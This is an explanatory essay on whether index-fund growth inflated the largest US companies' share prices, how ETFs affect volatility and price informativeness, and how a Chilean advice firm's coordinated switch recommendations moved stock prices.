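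Either way, the remaining active investors must sell some shares they would rather have kept, and the larger the company, the more its price must rise to persuade them. Suppose an investor has 6% of a portfolio in one giant and 0.02% in a small firm. If either company falls 10% because of bad luck of its own, the investor loses 0.6% of the portfolio on the giant or 0.002% on the small firm. The first risk is large enough that investors want extra expected return for bearing it, but the second is not. When index funds buy some of the giant's shares, active investors bear less of its risk, so they require less extra return and the price rises. The small firm's price barely moves because investors required almost no extra return to hold it.

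Investors can diversify away most of the risk that comes from a company's own luck, so they already apply a low discount rate to profits that depend on it. This strengthens the effect, because a cut in the discount rate raises the value of future profits by a larger percentage when the rate is low. A payment of $1 a year forever is worth $25 at a rate of 4% and $28.57 at 3.5%, or 14% more. The same half-point cut from 8% raises the value by less than 7%.

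### The loop that weakens the opposition

When noise traders favour a very large company, its stock may become so expensive that active investors bet against it. In the model, these investors have a reason to reduce their bets as the price rises further, even though a higher price would seem to justify larger ones.

Suppose a hedge fund has sold short 100,000 shares at $100. On an ordinary day the price moves 2%, so the fund gains or loses $200,000. Index buying then pushes the price to $150. A 2% move is now $3 a share, so the fund gains or loses $300,000 on an ordinary day without having traded. To return to its original level of risk, it has to buy back a third of the shares, which pushes the price up again.

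Most mutual funds can't sell short, but they can give a very large company less weight than the index does. Inquire Europe's *In Case You Missed It* (2025), an account of a talk by Vayanos, describes the loop for these managers. Clients judge them partly on tracking error, which is how far their returns stray from the index. If a company is 5% of the index and 2% of a manager's fund, the gap between the two weights is 3 points. If the company's share price doubles while nothing else moves, it becomes 9.5% of the index and 3.9% of the fund, and the gap grows to 5.6 points. A manager who wants to return to a 3-point gap has to buy more of the stock after its price has doubled.

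Jiang and colleagues express the loop in one equation:

*(r + κ)a = 1 − ρσ²S·a²*

Here *a* is the number of dollars the share price moves when the firm-specific part of the dividend rises by $1, *r* is the interest rate, and κ is the speed at which an unusual dividend returns to normal. ρ is investors' dislike of risk, and σ is the size of the shocks to the dividend. *S* is the number of the company's shares that each active investor has to hold once index funds and noise traders have taken theirs, and it is negative if active investors are short.

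The calibration uses 3% for *r* and 4% for κ. If *S* is zero, *a* is 1/0.07, or about 14.3. Suppose instead that active investors are short and ρσ²*S* is −0.001, a value made up for this example. Putting 14.3 into the right-hand side gives 1.20, so *a* has to rise to 17.2. The higher *a* makes the right-hand side larger, so *a* rises again, to 18.5, and keeps rising until it settles at 20. The first round raises *a* by 20%, and the later rounds bring the total increase to 40%. The value investors put on the firm-specific dividends rises in the same proportion.

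If active investors own the shares, *S* is positive and the same term limits the price rise, because a higher price means larger swings, which make those investors want fewer shares. The runaway price rise therefore applies to very large companies that active investors are betting against.

The argument assumes that a company's dividends per share swing by more dollars when they are higher. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that if the swings stayed the same size, none of their main results would follow. They checked this by sorting S&P 500 companies by dividend. The fifth with the lowest dividends paid about 5 cents per share a quarter, with typical changes of 2.4 cents, while the top fifth paid 78 cents, with changes of 8.5 cents. The swings grow with dividends but less than in proportion, as the model assumes. However, this compares different companies, while the model assumes the pattern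 holds for one company over time.

### How large the effect is in the model

To quantify the mechanism, Jiang and colleagues built an artificial market of 1,686 companies with roughly the size distribution of real American ones. The largest six are giants, like the real top six, which were worth an average of $2.2 trillion each in April 2024. Index investors grow from 10% to 60% of the total, and the entire increase comes from investors switching out of active funds. The large-firm index contains the top 186 companies. Where noise traders are present, they own 30% of the shares of half the companies in each size group.

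The table gives the resulting price changes in percent. The ranges cover two versions of the model, which differ in how strongly large and small companies depend on the general economy.

| Companies | Index of all firms, no noise traders | Large-firm index, no noise traders | Large-firm index, noise traders favour the firm | Large-firm index, noise traders avoid the firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 giants | 0 | 5.3 to 6.0 | 9.6 to 10.0 | 2.0 to 2.1 |
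| Next 30 | 0 | 1.5 to 1.7 | 2.1 to 2.3 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| Next 150 | 0 | 0.0 to 0.1 | 0.1 to 0.2 | −0.2 |
| Next 750 | 0 | −0.7 to −0.6 | −0.6 to −0.5 | −0.7 to −0.6 |
| Smallest 750 | 0 | −0.6 to −0.4 | −0.6 to −0.4 | −0.6 to −0.4 |

When investors switch to a fund that tracks an index of large firms, the whole market rises by about 1.5%, even though no new money enters it, because the largest firms' gains outweigh the small losses elsewhere. If the index holds only smaller companies, the same switch lowers the largest firms' prices by 7% to 10%. So index investing favours the largest firms only when the popular indices include them, which they do.

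New money also favours the largest companies somewhat. If savers bring cash into an index fund that holds every company, and nobody leaves active funds, all prices rise. In the more realistic version of the model, the smallest companies gain 7.7%, the middle group 6.0% and the largest 7.5%. The smallest gain a lot because they are the most exposed to the general economy, but the largest gain nearly as much despite being the least exposed.

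These figures depend heavily on the set-up. In a version with much more volatile dividends, the giants that noise traders favour gain 22% to 30%. The authors prefer the less volatile version because the other makes average share prices too low for the returns investors expect. In a simplified version with only three periods, the same giants gain less than 1% and the market as a whole falls. The favoured giants gain more than other companies in every version, so the model is a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its size.

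The main calibration may understate how much index money moves prices. Its investors trade readily against price changes, with a market-wide elasticity of 4 to 5, while Gabaix and Koijen estimate 0.2. If real investors respond that weakly, the effect would be much larger than the table suggests.

### What happened over 99 quarters

Jiang and colleagues then looked for the effect in data from the second quarter of 1996 to the end of 2020. They measured each quarter's inflow as the change since the previous quarter in the percentage of the S&P 500's total value that S&P 500 index funds owned. A rising market doesn't by itself count as an inflow, because the funds' assets and the value of the index rise together. The average inflow was 0.05% of the index per quarter, with a standard deviation of 0.09%.

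They compared these inflows with the largest companies' returns relative to the index, accounting for the index's return, its return in the previous quarter and the VIX, a measure of how volatile traders expect the market to be. The t-statistic in the table shows how large each estimate is relative to its uncertainty, and values above about 2 are unlikely to arise by chance.

| Companies in the S&P 500 | Extra quarterly return with an inflow one standard deviation higher | t-statistic |
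|---|---|---|
| Top 10 | 0.69% | 2.5 |
| Top 50 | 0.53% | 3.7 |
| Top 100 | 0.30% | 3.0 |
| Top 150 | 0.21% | 2.3 |
| Top 200 | 0.15% | 1.6 |

The model predicts this steady decline down the table. Inflows are also associated with a rising share of the index for the ten largest companies.

Firm-specific volatility, the part of a stock's swings that common market factors don't explain, also changes as predicted. When inflows are one standard deviation higher, it rises in the next quarter by 3.6% for the top 50 companies and by 1.9% for the rest. The difference between the two groups is statistically significant, but the 1.9% rise on its own is not.

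In the model, flows into the S&P 600, an index of small companies, shouldn't favour its largest members, because even those firms are too small for their individual ups and downs to matter to anyone's portfolio. In fact, the largest tenth of the S&P 600 did slightly worse than the index when money came in, by an amount that could easily be chance. This counts against the idea that index inflows simply coincide with times when investors prefer whatever is biggest in its category, though inflows could still coincide with times when investors prefer Apple and Microsoft.

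### Is the cumulative effect really 29%?

The average inflow is 0.05/0.09 of a standard deviation, so an average quarter adds 0.528% × 0.05/0.09, or about 0.29%, to the relative return of the top 50. Over 99 quarters this adds up to 29%, and Jiang and colleagues conclude that the growth of index investing made a company that stayed in the top 50 throughout rise that much more than the index.

The published figures are rounded, so the total could be anywhere from about 25% to 34%. An average inflow reported as 0.05% could be anything from 0.045% to 0.055%, and the standard deviation is rounded too. This uncertainty matters less than whether the quarterly effect is causal and whether it lasts.

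The top 50 companies did not beat the index in this period. They lagged it by an average of 0.17% a quarter, or about 17% in total. If inflows added 29%, the top 50 would otherwise have lagged by about 46%, which would need an explanation of its own. (The giants' share of the index could grow anyway, because the calculation picks the top 50 afresh each quarter. A company's climb into that group raises concentration without appearing in the group's returns.)

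The 29% estimate is also far larger than the model's. In the main calibration, the giants gain at most 4% relative to the large-firm index, and only if half of all investors switch. S&P 500 funds bought about 5% of the index over the period of the 29% rise, so each 1% they bought was associated with the top 50 rising about 6% more than the index. Haddad and colleagues' multiplier of roughly 2.5 for a typical stock measures the total price rise for each 1% of its shares bought, not the rise relative to the index.

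Jiang and colleagues offer two explanations for why the regression shows a larger effect than their calibrated model. First, there may be fewer truly active investors than they assumed, since many active funds have to stay close to their index. With fewer active investors, the real effect would be larger than the calibrated one. Second, the regression measures the price change in the same quarter as the inflow, some of which may later reverse, while the model describes lasting changes. Another possible explanation is that pension funds and near-index managers, who track the index outside S&P 500 funds, bought at the same time. In that case, the price change in the regression came from a much larger purchase than the measured inflows.

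Inflows may not cause all of the extra return. The economist Lorenzo Pandolfi, who discussed an early draft by Jiang and colleagues at a conference in 2022, pointed out that when large firms do well, index funds do well, and savers may respond by buying index funds. Events such as the Covid-19 pandemic could also have pushed money into index funds while hurting small companies more than large ones. Controlling for the index's return accounts for a general boom but not for one concentrated in the largest companies. Pandolfi urged Jiang and colleagues to find inflows unrelated to how large companies are performing.

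The published paper includes such a check. Many American employees put part of each pay cheque into index funds through their retirement plans, so inflows rise at the start of the month for reasons unrelated to Apple's prospects. Jiang and colleagues compared each company's returns in the first seven days of a month with its returns in the rest of that month. The top 10 companies gained an extra 0.028 percentage points a day in the first seven days relative to other companies, and the top 50 gained 0.022. For the top 150 and top 200, the difference was too small to distinguish from zero.

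This test is better evidence of cause than the quarterly regression, because large companies' performance doesn't decide when people get paid. It can't confirm the 29%, though, because it doesn't measure how much money arrived. It also only compares one part of the month with another, so it would give the same result if the largest companies' prices rose in the first week and fell back in the third. Money from pay cheques also goes into active funds, which may buy the largest companies too.

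Independent evidence suggests that such price changes can partly reverse. Chicago Booth Review's *The Hidden Cost of the Magnificent Seven* (2026) reports work by Lubos Pastor, Taisiya Sikorskaya and Jinrui Wang on a US tax rule under which, in at least half of a fund's portfolio, no single stock may exceed 5% of the fund's assets. The largest companies have grown so much that, in the third quarter of 2024, 171 funds with nearly $1.4 trillion were within 5 percentage points of the limit. Such funds tend to respond by selling shares in those companies. When enough of them sell, the share price falls even though nothing about the company has changed, and then recovers. In 2023–24 the affected stocks beat the others by 2.3% over the following six months.

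So fund trades unrelated to a company's prospects can move even the largest stocks, as Jiang and colleagues' argument requires, but in this episode the effect faded within months. It might fade more slowly for index funds, which rarely sell what they have bought. The episode also shows that something works against the loop, because funds that own a lot of the largest companies have to sell some of those shares as the companies grow.

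Dimensional's *Have Index Funds Built the Giants?*, an advertisement from a fund manager, uses ownership data to argue against a large effect. In April 2026, index funds owned a smaller percentage of the ten largest US companies than of other large companies. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because in the model the largest companies gain the most even though index funds own the same percentage of every company in the index. Their prices react more to the same purchase. The data do rule out the simpler explanation that index funds have bought an unusually large share of the largest companies.

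On this evidence, index money probably raises the largest companies' prices more than others', but the lasting effect is unlikely to be as large as 29%. An effect of about 2% to 10% would fit the main calibration, though the model is too uncertain for those to be firm limits.

### Other reasons the giants grew

The ten biggest stocks made up 17% of the S&P 500 in 2015, and the value of the top ten relative to the rest of the index has more than tripled since then. In compound terms, even a 29% boost would account for only about a fifth of that growth, and a 10% boost for less than a tenth. The comparison is rough, because the 29% figure is for the top 50 stocks over an earlier period, but it suggests that other causes explain most of the rise.

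Chance is one possible reason a few companies grow much larger than the rest. *Concentrating on Concentration* (Haghani and White, 2026) summarises a model by Bye, Kvaerner and Werker in which every company starts with the same size and prospects, and only luck separates them. After 50 years in the model, about 1% of the companies make up a third of the market's value.

In a simplified example, 1,024 companies start out worth $1 each. Each company's value then doubles or halves on the flip of its own coin, ten times in a row. If the flips come out in their expected proportions, one company doubles all ten times and ends up worth $1,024, and ten companies double nine times and end up worth $256 each. Those 11 companies, about 1% of the total, make up 38% of the total value by luck alone.

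Haghani and White, investment managers who favour capitalisation-weighting, also cite Bye and colleagues' finding that seven companies, including AT&T and General Motors, made up about a third of the US market in May 1932. Like the 1964 peak, this shows that a few companies can make up a large share of the market without index funds. It leaves open whether index funds have helped enlarge today's largest companies, although Haghani and White conclude that they have not.

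Profits are the more direct explanation for the growth of the largest companies. A share price is a company's earnings per share multiplied by what investors will pay for each dollar of earnings. The mechanism in Jiang and colleagues' model raises what investors will pay. If the largest companies grew because they earned more, index funds had little to do with it, at least directly. According to ThinkAdvisor, the seven largest technology companies increased their earnings per share by 21% in the third quarter of 2025, against 13% for the rest of the S&P 500. Bye and colleagues find that revenue, profit and cash flow have become concentrated along with market value.

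MFS's *Why Index Concentration Will End*, from a firm that sells actively managed funds, compares the top ten companies' weight in the S&P 500 with their share of its profits since 1990. Their weight rose sharply in the late 1990s, when index funds were still small, and briefly exceeded their share of profits. The gap is smaller today. If index funds had pushed the largest companies' weight far above their share of profits, the gap should be wider now than it was in the late 1990s.

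The multiples are less informative. Haghani and White report that the seven giants trade at 35 times last year's earnings, the same as the S&P 500 technology sector, while mid-sized technology companies trade at 45 times. But Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia make up much of the sector's value, so its multiple was likely to be similar. The figure for mid-sized companies comes from a random sample of 20, and investors may pay more for them because they expect faster growth. The comparison still makes a very large index effect harder to believe.

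High prices across the whole market have other possible causes too. US companies' market value has been unusually high relative to their earnings and output for 25 to 30 years. *Valuing the Capital* (Lewis, 2026) summarises a working paper in which Atkeson, Heathcote and Perri attribute this to a fall in the share of corporate output that goes to workers, combined with weak corporate investment. In Jiang and colleagues' model, a switch to index funds adds 1.5% to the whole market, which is small next to changes of that kind.

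Many researchers have studied why a few "superstar firms" came to dominate their industries. David Autor and colleagues argued in 2020 that the rise of these firms accounts for both growing concentration and the falling share of income going to workers. Jiang and colleagues suggest that index funds may have contributed to that rise. A company with a high share price can raise money more cheaply, and if it uses the money to expand, its profits grow as well. Part of the largest companies' earnings would then be an indirect result of index investing, and comparing share prices with earnings would miss this effect.

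Nobody has measured whether cheap capital helps index-owned companies outgrow their rivals, and Jiang and colleagues leave the question for future work. If it did, one would expect these companies to invest more. But Jiang and colleagues cite a 2017 finding by Germán Gutiérrez and Thomas Philippon that companies in which index funds own a large share invest less, which Gutiérrez and Philippon explain by the way such companies are governed.

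## What index funds do to volatility and to the information in prices

If demand for stocks is 11% less elastic than it was, everyday buying and selling should move prices more. Prices also swing when they respond quickly to real news, so larger swings aren't always a bad sign. The important questions are whether the extra movement is noise and whether prices still reflect what investors could find out about each company.

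Much of the evidence on noise concerns exchange-traded funds (ETFs), which savers can trade throughout the trading day, unlike ordinary index mutual funds. Between 2006 and 2013, about 3% of the average American ETF's shares changed hands each day, compared with 1% for the average stock, according to Da and Shive (2017), in *Exchange traded funds and asset return correlations*.

### How trading in a fund reaches the stocks it holds

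Suppose each share of an ETF represents $100 worth of stocks, and a wave of buyers pushes the ETF's price to $100.20. Trading firms can then sell the ETF at $100.20, buy the stocks for $100 and keep the difference. This is arbitrage, and it pulls the two prices back together. But to do it, the firms have to buy every stock in the ETF, which pushes up the stocks' prices. If the original buyers had learned nothing new about the companies, those prices should later fall back.

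Ben-David, Franzoni and Moussawi (2018), in *Do ETFs Increase Volatility?*, tested this account against an older argument for the opposite effect. People who want to trade the whole market quickly might use the ETF instead of the stocks, so the ETF absorbs their trades and the stocks become less volatile.

Their results favour the first account. They measured how much of each company ETFs owned and found that a typical increase in that share moved an S&P 500 stock of median volatility to between the 55th and 64th percentiles. This comparison can mislead, because fund companies may launch ETFs in sectors that are already fashionable and volatile. So they also looked at moves between the Russell 1000 and the Russell 2000, as Haddad and colleagues did. A company that drops into the Russell 2000 gains index-fund owners without having changed much. The increase in ETF ownership after a switch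 moved the median stock to the 65th percentile.

Other economists have since found selection bias in many studies of Russell switches, meaning the companies that switched already differed from the ones that stayed. *On Index Investing* (Coles, Heath and Ringgenberg, 2022) uses a cleaner comparison. Since 2007, a company has changed index only if its size takes it past a band around the boundary. The paper compares companies that landed just past the edge of the band with companies that landed just short of it, between 2007 and 2016. For example, one company might lose 12.1% of its value and switch, while a similar one loses 12% and stays.

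When a company dropped into the Russell 2000, index funds' ownership of it rose by about 1.8 percentage points, from around 10%, and its daily volatility rose by about 6.6%. When a company moved up out of the index, index funds' ownership fell by about 1.2 points and volatility fell by 4.8%. Chance could just about explain the first volatility result alone, but it is less likely to make volatility move in the same direction as index ownership in two separate groups of companies.

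Ben-David and colleagues tested whether the extra volatility was noise by checking whether the price changes lasted. Real news changes a price permanently, while the effect of buying by people with no new information should fade. They found that most of the price change that accompanies money entering or leaving an ETF reverses over the next 40 days.

In a 2015 draft, Ben-David and colleagues also tested whether ETF trading disturbs stocks through arbitrage. They found that it disturbed a stock less when arbitrage in that stock was expensive, as expected if arbitrage is involved. The fee for borrowing a stock mattered only when the ETF was cheaper than the stocks it held, which is when trading firms have to borrow those stocks and sell them short. This pattern would be hard to explain if arbitrage played no part.

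This evidence doesn't show whether ETFs create new noise or just move it between stocks. Short-term traders may have moved from stocks that few ETFs hold to ETFs that hold other stocks, which would make the first group less volatile and the second more volatile. Ben-David and colleagues found that average volatility was higher when ETFs owned more of the market, which suggests new noise. This is weaker evidence than the Russell comparison, because many other things about markets changed in the same years.

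### Days and years

Noise that reverses within weeks affects short-term and long-term investors very differently. Suppose a company's true value never changes, and its share price each day is that value plus a new random error of typically 1%. The price changes by about 1.4% on a typical day, because today's error replaces yesterday's. It also changes by only about 1.4% over a typical year. If daily changes of that size lasted, they would add up to a typical change of about 22% over a year.

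The volatility that Ben-David and colleagues measured matters to someone who has to sell this week, but much less to someone saving for retirement. Jiang and colleagues found that the largest firms' volatility rose after money entered index funds. That rise may not fade in the same way, because in their model it comes from a lasting change in how strongly prices respond to dividends.

### Stocks that move together

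Arbitrage in an ETF affects all its stocks at the same time, so they should move together more. Da and Shive tested this on 549 ETFs and 4,887 stocks between July 2006 and December 2013. When an ETF's turnover was one standard deviation higher, the average correlation between its stocks was 1% higher. An extra percentage point of ETF ownership also raised a stock's beta (how much it tends to move when the market moves 1%) by 0.03, more than three times the effect of the same ownership by mutual funds.

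Stocks in the same ETF might move together because the companies are alike. To control for this, Da and Shive compared the smallest companies in the S&P 100, an index of very large firms, with the largest in the S&P 400, an index of medium-sized firms. They are similar in size but belong to different ETFs. When ETFs tracking the S&P 400 were more active, its largest companies moved more closely with the rest of the index than the smallest S&P 100 companies did.

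Some of this co-movement also looks like noise. Stocks with a lot of ETF activity tended to move in the opposite direction from the previous day's market, as if they had overshot and were coming back. The effect was strongest in small stocks and rarely traded ones, where a given purchase moves the price more.

Co-movement weakens diversification. The volatility of a large portfolio of similar stocks is roughly the volatility of one stock times the square root of the stocks' average correlation. If the correlation rises from 0.30 to 0.31 and nothing else changes, the portfolio's volatility rises by less than 2%. This increase is small, though ETFs have grown a great deal since 2013.

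The Russell switches suggest a larger effect. Coles and colleagues found that a company's beta rose by 0.30 when it dropped into the Russell 2000, more than five times what Da and Shive's figure implies for a 1.8-point increase in ownership. Investors who track the index without using index funds probably account for part of the difference. Coles and colleagues also warn that joining an index may change who studies and trades a stock for reasons unrelated to index funds.

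### What prices reveal before the news comes out

A share price is useful partly because it reflects what many investors have learned. An investor who finds a retailer's shops empty can sell the shares before the company reports bad results, which pushes the price down and passes the information on to other investors. Index funds do no such research, so if they replace investors who did, prices should contain less information before announcements.

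Sammon (2025), in *Passive Ownership and Price Informativeness*, estimates that thirty years of growth in passive ownership cut the information that reaches prices before earnings announcements by about a quarter of its average level. This drop is only a sixth of a standard deviation because companies differ widely on this measure.

Slides on an earlier draft by Sammon (2022) show how he measured the information in prices. One measure compares the share price just before an earnings announcement with the price just after. Suppose a share ends up 5% higher after good results. The measure is 0.99 if the share had already risen 4% in the month before, and 0.96 if it had risen only 1%. Another measure is the fraction of a year's volatility that occurs on the days when companies report earnings. If investors learn less in advance, more of the price movement has to happen on those days.

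In that draft, a 15-point rise in passive ownership lowered the first measure by 0.007, about half of its actual fall between the 1990s and the 2010s. The same increase in ownership raised the share of volatility on earnings days by 5.9 points, out of an actual rise of about 15 points.

Those figures come from comparing companies over time. Sammon also used additions to the S&P 500, which gave a much larger effect on earnings-day volatility. For a 15-point rise in passive ownership, the effect would be about 28 points, nearly double the total change that occurred. Joining the S&P 500 probably changes more than who owns the shares, so this estimate is hard to take at face value. The Russell switches gave an estimate close to the main one.

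If prices now contain less information before earnings, a trader might expect to profit by doing the missing research, or by betting on bigger moves on the day with options, which are contracts that pay off when a share price moves far enough. Other traders already expect the bigger moves, and Sammon found that options covering earnings announcements have become more expensive. He attributes about half of the increase to passive ownership.

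### Why less research might leave prices unchanged

Coles and colleagues also found that index funds reduce research, but they reached the opposite conclusion about prices. Their reasoning comes from a 1980 paper by the economists Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz.

When few investors study a company, its price is often wrong, and those who read its accounts can profit. As more investors take up research, the price becomes more accurate and the profit shrinks, until the last one to start only just breaks even. Research, like watching for price dips, therefore becomes more profitable when others stop doing it. If some researchers switch to index funds, other active investors replace them until the profit falls back to its earlier level.

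Coles and colleagues put index funds into this model. A share's payoff has a part that research can reveal, with variance σθ², and a part nobody can foresee, with variance σε². Investors' dislike of risk is ψ, and research costs *c*. The correlation between the price and the part that research can reveal is then

*ρ = √(1 − (σε²/σθ²)(e^(2ψc) − 1))*

The share of investors who index does not appear in the formula, so changing it does not affect the correlation. With the paper's illustrative values (0.2 for σθ², 1 for σε², 0.3 for ψ and 0.1 for *c*), the correlation is 0.83. Halving the cost of research raises it to 0.92.

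They conclude that total research falls as people switch to index funds, yet prices stay equally informative. Both results are hard to get from their equations. In the paper's appendix, the price reveals less about the company's prospects if a smaller share of all investors do research and random trading stays the same. To keep the price equally informative, the remaining active investors must do enough extra research to replace all that was lost. With the values above, about 71% of all investors have to be researchers, which is impossible once more than 29% of them index.

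Both can be true if the people who switch to index funds stop making random trades. Someone who buys shares on a hunch adds noise to prices, so when that person switches to an index fund, less research is needed to keep prices accurate. The argument therefore depends on who switches as well as how many.

### The same switches, different answers

The table shows what Coles and colleagues measured after companies switched indexes. The changes are in log points, which are close to percentages for small changes.

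| Measure of research | Company drops into the Russell 2000 (more index-fund ownership) | Company moves up to the Russell 1000 (less) |
|---|---|---|
| Google searches | −3.8 | +4.4 |
| Views of company filings | −24.8 | +20.3 |
| Analyst reports | −10.8 | +14.3 |

The changes in Google searches could easily be due to chance. The other results are clearer, especially for companies moving up. Views of filings fell by 24.8 log points, or about 22%, although the paper's introduction gives the fall as 14.1%. Sammon's draft also reports a decline, in which a 15-point rise in passive ownership goes with about 1.7 fewer analyst estimates per company, from an average of 8.6.

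Coles and colleagues then tested prices in several ways. They used the variance ratio to check whether the variance of price changes over four days was four times the variance over one day, as it should be if price changes are unpredictable. They also looked at whether prices kept drifting after earnings announcements, which would mean that investors were slow to absorb the news, and at a score that combines 11 known patterns of mispricing. None of these measures changed significantly when companies switched index.

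These null results are weaker evidence than they look. In this sample, an earnings surprise worth 1% of the share price was followed by an average drift of 4.3%. The test could reliably detect only changes in drift of at least 8 to 10 percentage points, so the drift could have doubled without a clear result. The variance-ratio test was more sensitive, since it could reliably detect a change of 0.07 when the ratio was typically about 0.4 away from 1. But index-fund ownership of these companies rose by only 1.8 percentage points. The test would probably have missed a change of 0.035 in the ratio, and if that effect grew in proportion to ownership, a 15-point rise would produce a change of nearly 0.3.

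Sammon studied almost the same switches, also after 2007 and within 100 places of the edge of the band, and found harm. He followed companies for five years on each side of the switch instead of one, which gave him many more announcements. The larger difference is in what the two studies measured. Suppose a company announces good profits and its shares rise 5% in all. In one market, they rise 4% beforehand as investors find out and 1% on the day of the announcement, while in another they rise the full 5% that day. Neither price drifts afterwards, and neither has to follow a pattern a trader could exploit, so both would pass the tests Coles and colleagues used. But investors in the first market knew far more in the weeks before the announcement.

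Both findings can therefore be right. Prices may absorb public news as quickly as before while containing less information that isn't yet public. Coles and colleagues' model describes the link between the price and what research can reveal, and Sammon's measure comes closer to testing that link.

Other work suggests that company size matters too. *Indexing and Stock Price Efficiency* (2015) reports that among large American stocks, more indexing goes with stronger drift after earnings announcements and price changes that are less random. This contrasts with Coles and colleagues' result for medium-sized companies. Indexing seems to help very small companies. *Does Stock Indexing Impede or Facilitate Arbitrage and Price Discovery?*, a CLS Blue Sky Blog post by Byung Hyun Ahn of the fund manager Dimensional and Panos Patatoukas of the University of California, Berkeley, reports no effect at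 the boundary between the Russell 1000 and 2000. But when very small companies joined the Russell 2000, their shares became easier to trade and their prices adjusted faster to news.

Ahn and Patatoukas attribute this to lending. Index funds hold large blocks of shares and lend them for a fee to investors who want to sell short, which makes it easier to bet against an overpriced small company. This effect requires only that the funds own and lend shares, while the noise Ben-David and colleagues describe arises when people trade the funds themselves. A saver who buys an index mutual fund every month and holds it for decades does no research and adds to the supply of shares to borrow, but contributes little to daily volatility.

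Buss and Sundaresan's *More Risk, More Information* argues that passive ownership encourages research by making capital cheaper for companies, which then invest in riskier projects. Their profits become harder to predict, so active investors have more reason to study them. This might offset some of the lost research, but only if companies do invest more, and the evidence on companies with many index-fund owners offers little support for that.

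### The market as a whole

The Russell comparisons are all between groups of stocks, so they would miss an effect that was the same for every stock. Economists have no unaffected group to compare the whole market with, so they have relied more on theory to study market-wide effects.

*Asset pricing with index investing* (Chabakauri and Rytchkov, 2021) models a market with two stocks and two kinds of investor. Professionals mind risk less than the others and hold more of their wealth in stocks. Good news therefore raises their share of the market's wealth, and because they are more willing to take risks, all prices rise further than the news alone would push them. Bad news does the reverse.

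When the other investors trade only the index instead of individual stocks, they buy and sell both stocks in lockstep, which adds volatility. But they can no longer share risks with the professionals as finely, which weakens the amplification just described. In the model, the second effect is larger, so the market's volatility falls. The correlation between the stocks may rise or fall.

If index funds instead bring in people who previously owned no stocks, risk-sharing increases, and both volatility and correlation rise. The effect of index funds on volatility therefore depends on where the money comes from. Chabakauri and Rytchkov assume that everybody is rational and has the same information, which leaves out both short-term ETF traders and investors' research. We can't use their model to judge whether indexing would still calm markets given the daily noise that Ben-David and colleagues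 found.

Bond and García (2022), in *The Equilibrium Consequences of Indexing*, add differences in how much investors know. When indexing becomes cheaper, people who know little about stocks enter the market through index funds, and the price of the whole index becomes less closely tied to companies' prospects. The least informed of those who traded individual stocks stop doing so. The remaining traders are therefore better informed on average, and the prices of individual stocks become more accurate relative to one another.

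Grossman and Stiglitz argue that a shortage of research corrects itself, but in Bond and García's model the shift toward indexing reinforces itself. People with little information prefer to trade against others who know little, so each poorly informed saver who enters the index makes it more attractive to the next, while trading individual stocks becomes less attractive to non-experts. Bond and García also discuss a rival model with the opposite result, in which indexing makes the prices of individual stocks less accurate and leaves the price of the whole market as accurate as before.

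The fall in views of company filings is some evidence against the idea that only the least informed investors leave, since people who trade on a hunch don't usually read filings. It isn't decisive, because the count doesn't distinguish amateurs from hedge fund analysts. Across the whole market, Coles and colleagues found that index funds' share of the average company rose from 2% to 11% between 2007 and 2016, while the average variance ratio moved from 1.16 to 1.10, slightly closer to the ideal of 1. Indexing plainly did not ruin the market's ability to absorb news in those years, but trading also became faster and cheaper, which could have hidden a modest loss.

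## Cases where many savers followed one shared adviser or rule

Unlike an index fund, an AI assistant might tell savers to sell, so it helps to know what happens when a large group of them gets the same instruction to trade. In Chile, hundreds of thousands of people moved their pensions between stocks and bonds on the advice of one small firm, and the Chilean stock market jumped or dropped each time. In the United States, target-date retirement funds move far more money by formula, and prices seem to be a little steadier as a result.

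### How one email moved billions of dollars

Chilean workers have to pay 10% of their taxable income into a personal retirement account. Starting in 2002, every pension company offered five funds, ranging from A, which held the most stocks, to E, which held almost only Chilean bonds. Savers could switch between them any day. Between 2011 and 2014, the funds held about $150 billion, around 60% of Chile's GDP, and owned close to 30% of the shares available to trade on the Chilean stock market.

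Felices y Forrados ("Happy and Loaded") opened in 2011. For about $20 a year, it told subscribers by email or on its website when to switch funds, usually from fund A to fund E or back, with little explanation. It grew through social media. By 2020 it had 130,000 paying subscribers and 690,000 followers on Facebook, according to Aldunate, Da and colleagues (2023), in *Pension Fund Flows, Exchange Rates, and Covered Interest Rate Parity*.

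Da, Larrain and colleagues studied how these emails affected the market in *Destabilizing Financial Advice* (2018). The detailed figures come from a 2016 version of the same study, *Coordinated Noise Trading*. The firm never disclosed its method, but it was more likely to recommend stocks after a good week for Chilean stocks, and bonds after a good week for bonds. This trend-chasing explains only a small part of its choices, most of which had no visible connection to market data.

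The firm advertised a return of 26.5% from July 2011 to March 2014, against 21.0% for fund E and 15.8% for fund A. Much of that lead came from its first recommendation, made just before stocks fell, when it had hardly any followers. Savers who started with the fifth recommendation, in March 2012, would have done better staying in either fund. Aldunate and colleagues found that the strategy lagged fund A in six of the eight years after 2012, mostly by amounts that could be chance. The advice therefore probably contained no information about future returns, which makes this case a good test of the effects of coordinated trading alone.

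Each recommendation typically moved $1 billion to $4 billion between the two funds. Fund A held $28 billion and fund E $14.1 billion, so the managers often had to trade 10% of their stocks and 20% of their bonds within a few days. Although only about 17% of fund A was in Chilean shares, a $2.5 billion switch meant trading about $395 million of them, nearly twice the market's normal daily turnover of $205 million.

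The followers owned a small part of the country's pension money. Aldunate and colleagues examined individual transfers from 2014 to 2020 and counted those that matched a recommendation made in the previous two weeks or so. These made up 45% of all transfers and came from 383,716 people, whose average balance was about $22,500. Together they held roughly $8.6 billion, or 5% of the $175 billion in the system. This estimate is rough because some savers will have made the same switch by coincidence.

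### What the switches did to prices

Da and colleagues compared Chilean stocks with world stocks after the first 15 recommendations. On the first day, Chilean stocks moved 1.06% in the recommended direction relative to world stocks. The gap stayed roughly constant for about eight days and vanished within 15 trading days.

A firm that chases trends will often recommend stocks when they are already rising, so its recommendation may not have caused the first day's move. When Da and colleagues controlled for past returns, interest rates and other market conditions, the effect was still 0.77%. They also built a statistical model of the firm's behaviour and used it to pick 17 dates between 2003 and 2006 when the firm might have sent an email had it existed. Prices did nothing unusual on those dates. The firm's later recommendations, made when it was better known, had more than twice the effect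 of its earlier ones. Together, these checks strongly suggest that the advice caused the move.

Most of the price change came on the first day, although the pension companies had four business days to complete a switch and spread their trades over about two weeks. Some managers probably started early. Other investors could also buy ahead of them, knowing that a large purchase was coming. This would explain why the first-day effect was concentrated in recommendations to buy stocks, since limits on short selling in Chile made it harder to trade ahead of a sale.

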